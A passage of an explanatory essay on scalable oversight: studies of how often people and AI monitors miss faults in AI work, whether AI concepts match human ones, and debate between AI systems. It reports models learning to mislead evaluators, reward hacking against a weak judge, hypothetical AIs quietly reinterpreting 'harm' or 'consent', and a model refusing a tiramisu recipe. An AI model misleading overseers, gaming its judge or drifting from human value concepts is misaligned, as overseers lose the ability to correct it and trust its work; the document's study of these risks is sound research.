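The models' accuracy barely changed, but people's approval of their work rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. With the first reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent as much time on the trained models' work as on the original models', so lack of effort does not explain their errors. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being right, their work misled people far less often, so the flawed reward probably caused the problem.

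A measure of the capability gap based on how often the models were right would have barely changed, although the evaluators had moved much closer to their detection limit. The evaluators worked under time limits and would surely have caught more if they'd had an afternoon, but developers collect a lot of feedback from people in a hurry.

### Confident overseers

More recent studies have found that people also miss faults in the work of systems that are not trying to evade detection. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers. An *assertion* is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result, for example that a list is sorted and has no repeats. The programmers saw short functions with assertions written by language models and judged whether each assertion was correct.

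They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both. In other words, they approved 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. Goldman's method for weighing an expert's opinion also works for an overseer's approval:

P(approves | correct) ÷ P(approves | incorrect) = 0.74 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 1.45

If an assertion has a 50% chance of being right, a programmer's approval raises that chance to only about 59%. At the detection limit, programmers approve right and wrong assertions equally often, so their approval provides no evidence. Adding an explanation in ordinary English gave no overall benefit, and poor explanations made the programmers more confident than they were with no explanation.

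GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, and both models were years old by the time of the study. The functions were short enough to fit in a survey. So the programmers came close to the limit even though there was no large gap in ability and they could in principle have worked through the material line by line.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) used tasks closer to everyday work in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent, and arranged for some of its programs to pass the visible checks but break one of the task's requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 faults, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

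Beginners fixed 16.7% of the faults, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the figures are imprecise, but they fit the rising part of the curves that Engels and colleagues drew for AI overseers. Success varied even more between faults, from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

Participants also became more alert after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without any fault came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people overseeing a system that is nearly always right may miss more of its hidden faults, because they rarely see an obvious failure that would make them look harder.

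A better interface may not make overseers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies in which people checked records of an AI agent's work. A new interface, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster. It also made them more confident but had no meaningful effect on how often they were right.

### When overseers stop adding anything

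An overseer can appear to be doing well while contributing less and less. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people who could talk to a language model answered questions better than either people or the model alone. The original researchers partly credited participants' skill at cross-examining the model. But on factual questions, people who talked to it for longer tended to do worse. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

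Suppose an overseer knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions, and a model gets 75 right but misses 5 of her 20. If she answers her 20 and leaves the rest to the model, together they get 80 right, which looks like successful oversight. Then the developers release a better model that gets all of her 20 right and makes 20 mistakes elsewhere. Together they still get 80, but so does the model alone. She knows as much as she did before, but she can't detect any of the new model's mistakes because they are all on questions she can't answer.

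In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave freelancers 48 questions over several weeks, on surgery, two areas of law and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the participants saw a model's answer and could research it online. Researching the answers made them more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The participants knew the model was usually right, which may have led them to read ambiguous evidence in its favour. The study tested only simple forms of oversight, and Recchia and colleagues warn that it provides little evidence about more elaborate ones.

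How much people can add depends on the task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 members of the public with GPT-5 mini, a small model that was no longer among the best when the study appeared. Overall, the people's majority vote was right 49.9% of the time and the model was right 68.9% of the time. The table shows some of the tasks.

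| Task | People, by majority vote | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a hidden agenda in a conversation | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Answering factual questions with a web search | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| Answering questions about a long text | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| Detecting sabotage by an AI agent | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Answering graduate-level science questions | 44.3% | 68.2% |

People matched the model only at detecting hidden agendas, where they got one more question right out of 60. They tended to notice the kinds of manipulation they might meet in everyday life, while the model was better at detecting technical threats. This fits the suggestion that an overseer can reach the detection limit in one subject well before another.

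Oversight depends most on people being right when the AI is wrong, which happened on only 8.9% of the items, or fewer than a third of the model's mistakes. Overseers would also have to know which items those were, and the model's confidence was a poor guide. Experts would probably have done better on the science questions, though a stronger model would have too.

### Knowing what to look for

Some failures of detection have little to do with ability. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, separates what a monitor misses from what nobody could have found. Suppose a monitor sees one record of a system's behaviour and must say whether it is good or bad, and that both are equally common. The best accuracy any monitor can reach is

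½ + ½ × TV

Total variation distance (TV) measures how different the records of good and bad behaviour are. It is 0 if both kinds of behaviour produce the same records, and 1 if no record could come from both. For example, if 30% of bad records contain a telltale sign and the other 70% look just like good ones, TV is 0.3 and the best monitor is right 65% of the time. If an owner sees only a perfectly faked picture of her diamond, TV is 0, and however clever she is, she can do no better than chance without another source of evidence.

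Xu tested nine AI models as monitors, from a small open model to some of the leading models of 2024 and 2025. With TV at 0, they all performed at about chance, the best possible result. With TV at 1, a program of about twenty lines was right every time, but the models averaged only 60.9% accuracy. The more capable models did not do noticeably better, though nine models are too few to detect a weak relationship, so capability may still help somewhat.

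Telling the monitors what to compare did help. In another test, it raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8% and closed 61% of the gap between them and the simple program. They had already been able to make the right comparison but mostly hadn't made it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports a similar effect for AI models that check a chain of reasoning for missing steps. The models caught 31% of the omissions after a general instruction and 79% after one that described the kinds of error to look for, with the same rate of false alarms. Omissions were the hardest errors for people to find too, probably because a missing step, unlike a false statement, isn't on the page to be noticed.

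This is encouraging for faults that overseers can describe in advance, but less so for reinterpreted concepts. Telling overseers to check whether a system still counts humiliation as a harm would be very useful, but someone would first have to suspect that it might have stopped. Until then, the only sign of the change might be an omission, such as humiliation missing from a risk assessment. Overseers could work through a long list of possible changes, but it would contain only the ones people had thought of.

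### Lies, mistakes and changed concepts

All these experiments used faults that the researchers could recognise. A program either met its requirements or didn't, and the player in Mafia knew which side he was on. The overseer and the system used words in the same way, and the system's fault was a false statement or a mistake. A system that has reinterpreted a concept may make neither, so these success rates don't apply to it and could be too high or too low.

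A changed concept might escape detection at a much smaller capability gap than a lie would. Suppose a hospital's AI comes to count any yes from a patient as consent, even if it chose its wording because it predicted that he would then say yes. Everything it tells him is true, and the forms are complete. An overseer nearly as capable as the AI who looked for lies and mistakes would find none. In Xu's terms, the evidence might be in the choice of words, but the overseer would have no reason to make the comparison that reveals it.

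A change in an AI's concepts might be obvious even at a capability gap where a lie would succeed. Suppose a medical AI comes to count only lasting damage as harm, and so stops trying to prevent pain. It has no reason to hide this, because by its own standards nothing is wrong. It will openly recommend a painful procedure and explain why if asked. A visitor with no medical training could see that the patient is in agony.

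The Elo formula fits only contests in which both sides are trying to win. A system that sincerely believes it has kept its original concept is not competing with its overseer. If it noticed that people disapproved, it might begin to conceal what it was doing, and the results on deception would then apply more directly.

Findings about one kind of misleading behaviour don't always transfer to another. Engels and colleagues told their models to deceive, which they admit is less realistic than training models to behave that way. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly detected a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did hardly better than chance on their own models, which had learned to mislead people as a side effect of ordinary training.

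In a more direct test, researchers would train a model to use a concept with a known alteration, such as a version of "harm" that leaves out humiliation. They would then ask overseers of different abilities whether anything had changed, without telling them which concept to examine. They could compare how often overseers reported a change in the altered model and in an unaltered one, and see how quickly the difference shrank as the capability gap grew. None of these experiments did this. The test would only cover alterations that people can think of and describe, and a system with a very different ontology might alter concepts in other ways.

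## Do AI systems use concepts that people cannot follow?

Overseeing an AI would be much easier if its concepts stayed close to ours however capable it became. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the claim that very different minds, learning about the same world, arrive at largely the same concepts. If it is true, an advanced AI's world model will contain something close to our "tree" and "planet", and perhaps our "harm", though overseers would still have to find those concepts and watch for changes in them. If it is false, the AI may have no concepts close to ours for overseers to find.

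### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has done much to develop the hypothesis, thinks it is probably right. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he traces most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky to whether it is. Yudkowsky, who was among the first to warn that AI could wipe out humanity, had written that the contents of GPT-3 were very likely alien and would not translate well into human thinking even if people could see past the numbers.

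Wentworth considers what would follow if Yudkowsky were right. In the extreme case, the translation of a human concept into the AI's internal language would be too long to fit inside the system. Developers couldn't give such an AI human values, or even get it to follow instructions as intended. If it cared about keeping "humans" around, it would mean its own version of the concept, and might replace us with something that satisfied that version using fewer resources. In a milder case, which Wentworth considers closer to what Yudkowsky's view implies, the translation fits but is long, so developers would need great precision to instil the concept. Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of catastrophe would be reasonable if natural abstraction fails, but he puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at 10 to 20%.

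Yudkowsky's reply was more qualified than the line about GPT-3. He would not be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons in an AI, because electrons are part of the natural world and any good predictor has to deal with them. He expects larger differences in concepts about what one can do with things, and the largest in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own makeup. For example, people call something "easy to understand" if it takes them little effort. An AI to which effort does not apply might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. Yudkowsky allowed that "easy to understand" might be general enough for an AI to have a counterpart. But he considers human values heavily reflective, as well as corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it.

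It isn't obvious which concepts are reflective. One reply in the discussion listed "appealing" as reflective and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not. Another objected that people judge marriage differently depending on how much weight they give to religion, law and custom, so a Catholic priest may say that a couple with an annulment were never married, while other people would say that they were. Harm and consent seem to depend on the people who use them at least as much as marriage does. Much of what people value concerns their own feelings and control over their own futures, whereas a robot whose only goal was to minimise the amount of blue in the universe would need no such concepts.

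However, a concept can depend on how humans are made without depending on how the AI is made. One commenter argued that an AI that predicts people well will represent their values, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. Knowing the right answer to a sum helps a teacher predict her pupils' mistakes. Similarly, an AI can better predict how people will struggle to explain their values if it represents those values.

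This argument is persuasive about what an AI will know, but as the same commenter pointed out, it gives no reason to think that the AI's own goals will use those concepts. Yudkowsky guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about whether machine learning can reliably aim an AI at any target, even one the AI has a concept for. Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either. So even if natural abstraction gave developers a target, they would still need a way to aim an AI at it.

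### Two cups of tea

Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell have looked for conditions under which a concept in one mind must have a counterpart in another. They call a concept that meets these conditions a *natural latent*. A latent is something that a model infers rather than observes directly.

Suppose somebody fills two cups from the same pot of tea. The strength of the tea meets both conditions:

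- *Redundancy:* anyone can find out the strength from either cup alone.
- *Mediation:* once you know the strength, tasting one cup tells you nothing more about the other.

Now suppose that an alien describes the tea in its own terms, B, which might concern the chemistry of leaves. Its predictions about the cups match ours, and B accounts for everything the cups have in common. If X₁ and X₂ are what the two cups are like, the strength is some function f(X₁) of the first cup and some function g(X₂) of the second, and these are always equal. But once the alien knows B, neither cup carries any further information about the other, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies. Therefore B must fix the strength:

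strength = h(B)

for some function h. The alien may have no word for strength, but its terms determine the strength of every pot. The mediation condition gives a result in the other direction, which is that strength determines any concept of the alien's that it could read from either cup. Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, and approximate versions of the results hold for them.

This makes natural abstraction quite plausible for a concept like "oak", since a botanist can recognise an oak from its leaves, its bark or its acorns. Harm and consent are harder cases. Whether a particular patient consented may depend on one conversation that left no other evidence. The general concept of consent appears in thousands of laws, novels and arguments, which is a reason to expect an AI trained on human writing to learn it, but those texts cover cases that people have already thought about.

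The proof also assumes that both minds make the same predictions, but an AI far ahead of its overseers would make better ones. And the proof doesn't limit how complicated h could be. If h took a million pages to write down, the human concept would be somewhere in the AI's ontology, but Wentworth's worry about long translations would still apply.

### What AlphaZero taught four champions

Researchers can test part of this question with chess. AlphaZero, a system from Google DeepMind, became far stronger than any person by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts could still be read accurately from its trained network. This is good evidence for convergence, because training did not reward AlphaZero for resembling people. AlphaZero and people seem to have reached some of the same ideas because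 they played the same game.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a less reassuring result from another chess model, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in its deeper ones, and they describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations. However, the last layers have to produce a move and may simply drop facts they no longer need, which would not mean that the model's concepts are alien.

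To look directly for concepts that people lack, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to top players. They represented each concept as a list of numbers, *v*, that picks out a pattern in the network's internal activity, *z*. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues took the continuation it preferred and a worse one that it had considered, and looked for a *v* that satisfied

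v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every move t

where z⁺ₜ is the activity at move t of the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ is the activity at the same point in the worse one. The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present, so a suitable *v* is something that the better plan has more of throughout. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something. Many lists of numbers can pass such a test, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which favours simple patterns. They also compared the preferred plan with worse plans that branched off later, to reduce the chance of finding a meaningless pattern.

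They then tested whether each candidate concept was teachable by showing positions that exemplified it to another AI agent that didn't have the concept, and checking whether the agent got better at playing similar positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, they compared positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games, and kept only concepts that contained information found only in AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

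Finally, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried more puzzles. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often the second time, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. In one example, AlphaZero withdraws White's queen and regroups on the other side of the board, whereas most players would attack Black's exposed king with a rook. AlphaZero's plan relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

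The 2025 journal version, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, calls the human study preliminary. Four players are too few to tell how much they gained from the concepts and how much from practice at an unusual kind of puzzle. Still, it is striking that the best players in the world could learn something from numbers inside a network, through examples and in a short time.

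The study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could never learn, because it kept only concepts that could be taught to another AI. The 97.6% of candidates it rejected don't provide an estimate either, since some may have been noise and others may have been useful ideas that one particular AI student failed to pick up. The researchers gave the remaining concepts to the people most likely to grasp them, and an ordinary club player might have learned nothing.

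The concepts the champions learned may not have been entirely new. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) reports that the discoveries often combined familiar chess concepts and applied them in ways that broke with human principles. Schut and colleagues conjecture that people learn fixed habits about which concepts matter in which positions, while AlphaZero has formed its own. If so, AlphaZero differs from the champions less in which concepts it has than in where it applies them. Overseers would find this kind of difference harder to notice, because each concept looks familiar until somebody examines a case where the AI applies it differently.

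The method also assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a reason for caution, because it describes a single trained direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. The chess study is partly protected against this problem because the researchers checked that their concepts taught something useful, but it could have missed concepts that AlphaZero represents in a more complicated way.

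The forum post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* connects the study to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. It cites Collin Burns's argument that methods needing no human labels should keep working on superhuman systems. Schut and colleagues' method needed no labels for its concepts, but it relied on AlphaZero's ranking of plans, which people can trust because AlphaZero wins.

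### New words for machine concepts

If an AI does divide the world differently, using our words for its concepts may hide the difference. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should coin new words. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather call its concept sentiment_M, where M stands for machine, as a reminder that the concept probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has looked for.

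They reject the idea that larger models will automatically converge on human concepts. They think the gap could seem to narrow while machines approach human ability, but is likely to widen once machines surpass it. They also note that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically alter a model's response, for reasons people can't yet explain. They concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any machine concept if the description is long enough. A long description would be more useful to a researcher with time to study it than to an overseer with three minutes to judge an answer.

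Their technique adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and adjusts only the numbers that represent that word, until the model responds to the word the way a set of examples demonstrates. In one test, they trained a word, good_M, to stand for whatever Gemma, a small Google model, rated as a good answer. Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked for extremely good_M answers, and 3.2 when asked for answers that were extremely *not* good_M. In one of the *not* good_M answers, it refused on safety grounds to give a recipe for tiramisu. The test is about as close as any of this work comes to naming a machine's own value concept. But because Gemma rated its own answers, the scores show only that the word matched its ratings, and we can't tell from them what Gemma based those ratings on.

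*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, a follow-up by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), tested whether a model can explain such a word. They trained words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. On average, using the word moved the model 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples. They then questioned the model about each word and had a stronger model summarise its answers. Using the summary in place of the word moved the model 83% of the way. So the model could largely describe in plain English what a word meant to it, although it had been trained only on examples, without definitions.

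Gemma's one-word synonyms were stranger. It offered "lack" for the invented word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma to "give me a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median response from Gemini, a much larger Google model that had never seen the invented word, also fell, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such a word a *machine-only synonym*.

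The two models agreed about "lack", but no person would have agreed with them. Both come from the same company, so they may have picked up the association from similar training. Still, the example shows that AI systems can converge with each other without converging with people, and only convergence with people would help a human overseer. It also shows that people can catch an unfamiliar usage when its effects are easy to measure, as with brevity, an ordinary concept that anyone can check by counting sentences.

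More recent work suggests that existing words can describe much of a model's internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in English and another copy to reconstruct the activity from that description. The descriptions became more informative during training. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. But a good reconstruction doesn't prove that a human reader has understood the description. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or readable, and in principle the two copies could come to use words the way Gemma and Gemini use "lack".

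### Noticing that something is missing

Overseers who can't name an AI's concept might still notice that their list of concepts is incomplete. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mathematical sign of this. Its example is a man who thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by his distance from each Pole. He expects that getting closer to one will always take him farther from the other. Then he dives into the ocean and gets closer to both. He can't explain this until he has the concept of depth below the surface of a round Earth.

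For two known concepts A and B and an unknown one C, Parisini and colleagues define *frustration* as

sign(A, B) ≠ sign(A, C) × sign(B, C)

where each sign is positive if the two concepts rise together and negative if one rises as the other falls. The two distances have a negative relation to each other. Depth has a negative relation to both, and two negatives multiply to a positive, so the three relations conflict.

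The same test might catch a problem with consent. Suppose overseers assume that patients who are given more information will be surer of their decisions, but an AI discovers a style of persuasion that makes patients surer while telling them less. The style is positively related to certainty and negatively related to information. The product of these relations is negative, which conflicts with the positive relation the overseers expected between information and certainty. The overseers would learn that something outside their concepts was affecting consent, even if they couldn't yet say what it was.

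The researchers looked for frustration by comparing two models. One had to make its predictions through concepts that people supplied, while the other found its own features in the same data. The researchers counted only the similarities that mattered for the prediction, because ordinary measures of similarity missed the effect. In one experiment, the task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. The first model was given the concepts of positive and negative sentiment, which tend to exclude each other, but not sentiment intensity, which rises with both. Adding intensity reduced the frustration between the other two. Adding a concept for wing pattern had a similar effect in a second experiment, where the task was to tell gulls from terns in pictures.

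These results are early, and in both experiments the statistical test gave p = 0.0488, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers already knew the missing concept, since they had left it out themselves, and any birdwatcher could understand it. The method also needs a reliable label for the outcome, which people can supply for sarcasm or seabirds but less easily for consent. Overseers would need something like a record of which patients later regretted their decisions, and a skilful enough persuader might prevent the regret too.

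### Reading single neurons

Yudkowsky's remark about GPT-3 reflected a common view of neural networks at the time. A *neuron* in a neural network is a unit that computes one number from its inputs. Anthropic (2023) wrote that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many of them responded to things that seemed unrelated. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network, often a *sparse autoencoder*, to separate the neurons' mixed activity into simpler features.

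Several studies in 2026 challenged this view. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features from sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped to find. He estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

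According to Cammarata, many neurons seem to do unrelated things because their functions expand in small steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would think its responses were unrelated. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single function, but he reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

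A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether short descriptions of neurons are useful. Given a description, another AI model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The study also found that some neurons have several unrelated functions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that superposition probably occurs in the channel that carries information between a model's layers, but not in these neurons.

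These findings are strong evidence against the idea that language models are entirely incomprehensible, but they do less to settle the dispute between Wentworth and Yudkowsky. Cammarata's examples include neurons for Donald Trump and the *Titanic*. These are things in the world that people write about constantly, so both sides would expect a model trained on human writing to have concepts for them. Yudkowsky's reply was about reflective concepts and what he expects of future systems much more capable than people.

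The closest evidence on a value concept comes from Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). They found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Models therefore seem to contain something like a concept of harm that people can locate, but these results don't show how closely it matches ours. A neuron that responded to every kind of harm except humiliation would also beat a keyword search, and the description "harm" would still separate most of the passages it responds to from random text. Tests like these can establish that a concept is roughly the right one, but they can't distinguish it from a reinterpreted concept that is also roughly right.

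Knowing which word a neuron promotes doesn't show what the model means by it. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that pushes a model towards "John" whether the name refers to John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, or the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron that pushed a model towards "consent" would likewise show when the model was about to use the word, but not what it would count as consent.

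People might also understand every neuron and still not follow what thousands of them do together. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that language models have a privileged set of representations that they can report and reason with, but that much more of their processing is automatic. The share of a model's work that appears in words may also be shrinking. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that over the past year Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand networks fully to work with nearer-term uses in safety.

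### Concepts without a score

The AlphaZero study worked because chess players can test an idea by whether it wins games. A champion who doubts that the quiet queen move is best can play it out against a strong opponent. He can learn from the result that AlphaZero's idea is sound before he fully understands it, which gives him a reason to change his own thinking.

Nothing plays this role for value concepts. Suppose researchers extracted harm_M from a medical AI and found that it did not apply to a drug that left patients contented but slightly less attached to their friends. Doctors might have called that a harm. The AI may have detected that the attachments were making the patients miserable, or its concept may have drifted. A ten-year trial could measure the patients' moods and count their friends, but it couldn't show whether the loss was a harm, even assuming the old concept clearly includes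 or excludes such a case.

Teaching the concept to overseers wouldn't solve the problem either. The grandmasters improved by the ordinary standard of chess, but an overseer who learned to classify cases by harm_M would have changed the standard she was supposed to apply. She would probably consider the change an improvement, as people usually do when they revise their concepts, and from then on she would approve of what the AI did.

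The evidence supports different conclusions for different kinds of concept. For things in the world that people often write about, natural abstraction looks better supported than when Wentworth wrote in 2024. In chess, a superhuman system had ideas that the best players lacked, but those players could learn at least some of them. There is good reason to expect that AI systems will know what people usually mean by honesty, harm and consent, but very little evidence about whether the concepts that guide their behaviour will stay close to that meaning as they become more capable.

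Researchers could still adapt part of the chess study to values, even without a way to score them. They could collect cases where a model's concept of harm disagrees with most people's, show overseers half of them along with the model's verdicts, and ask them to predict its verdicts on the rest. Successful predictions would show that people could follow the model's concept well enough to argue about it, though not that the model was right. If overseers at every level of ability tested did no better than chance, while another AI learned the pattern easily, that would be the first direct sign of a value concept that people cannot follow.

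## Can AI helpers or checks on results extend what overseers detect?

Overseers who can't follow an AI's reasoning can try getting help from another AI or checking the results instead. Similarly, a homeowner who knows nothing about wiring can catch a bad electrician by paying another one to inspect the work or by switching on the lights. Either approach could extend what overseers can detect, though further for some concepts than for others.

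### How debate works

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable AI systems argue about an answer and a weaker judge decides which of them is right. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. The judge has no time to read it all, so another AI reviews it, and the argument might go like this:

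1. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author traces the function through that input and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer picks one step, which relies on a library of existing code, and claims that the library doesn't behave that way.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version from the one in the documentation.

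The judge now has to check only which version the company runs. She can decide the debate without understanding the rest of the program.

In theory, debate can help because each round narrows the dispute. If one debater says a calculation of a million steps is correct, the other can say which half contains a mistake, then which quarter, and so on. After twenty rounds they are arguing about a single step. The original proof showed that a judge with limited time could settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it directly would take far too long. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect very little of the transcript. But the original proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so that the honest one can always find the mistake.

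### What happened when people tried it

Early experiments gave mixed results. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed this experiment and questioned how much the participants had added. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker AI models as judges to compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge can question it. Debate did better on every kind of task when the researchers randomly assigned the consultant the right or wrong answer to defend. That comparison is fairly easy for debate to win, because nobody contradicts a consultant who is defending a wrong answer. Debate did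 not consistently beat judges who answered the question themselves.

Debate had looked better in experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Some of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting the text to the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed this advantage. One model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge, which could see everything, decided whether the solution was correct. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two.

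The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings where it didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong solutions, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critic. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so a single critique worked about as well as a longer debate and took less computation.

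Earlier work on *critique models*, which look for faults in what other models write, also found that critiques help people catch errors in summaries and code, although the critiques sometimes describe problems that don't exist. According to Elasky and colleagues, that work found that larger models write better critiques but produce work that is harder to criticise. Critics may therefore not keep up with the systems they criticise.

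*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on human judges. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a clear improvement, though guessing would have scored 50%. Consultancy left accuracy at about half. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

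AI judges in the same study were less predictable. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but it lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) found that presentation tricks, such as jargon and padding, moved human judges' verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

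Debate may be more useful over a long period of training than in a single judgement. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the trained model soon learned to write incorrect solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. They had to limit the critic to 150 words because it otherwise learned to win nearly every debate by writing at length.

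### From noticing to recognising

All these experiments used questions with a known right answer, and none involved a changed concept. Debate could still help expose one, because training rewards debaters for persuading the judge, and a human judge still has the old concept. Even if both debaters are copies of an AI that no longer counts humiliation as a harm, a copy that knows what people mean by "harm" can win by pointing out that a treatment is humiliating. Debate therefore relies more on an AI knowing human concepts, which it probably will, than on its being guided by them, which is much less certain.

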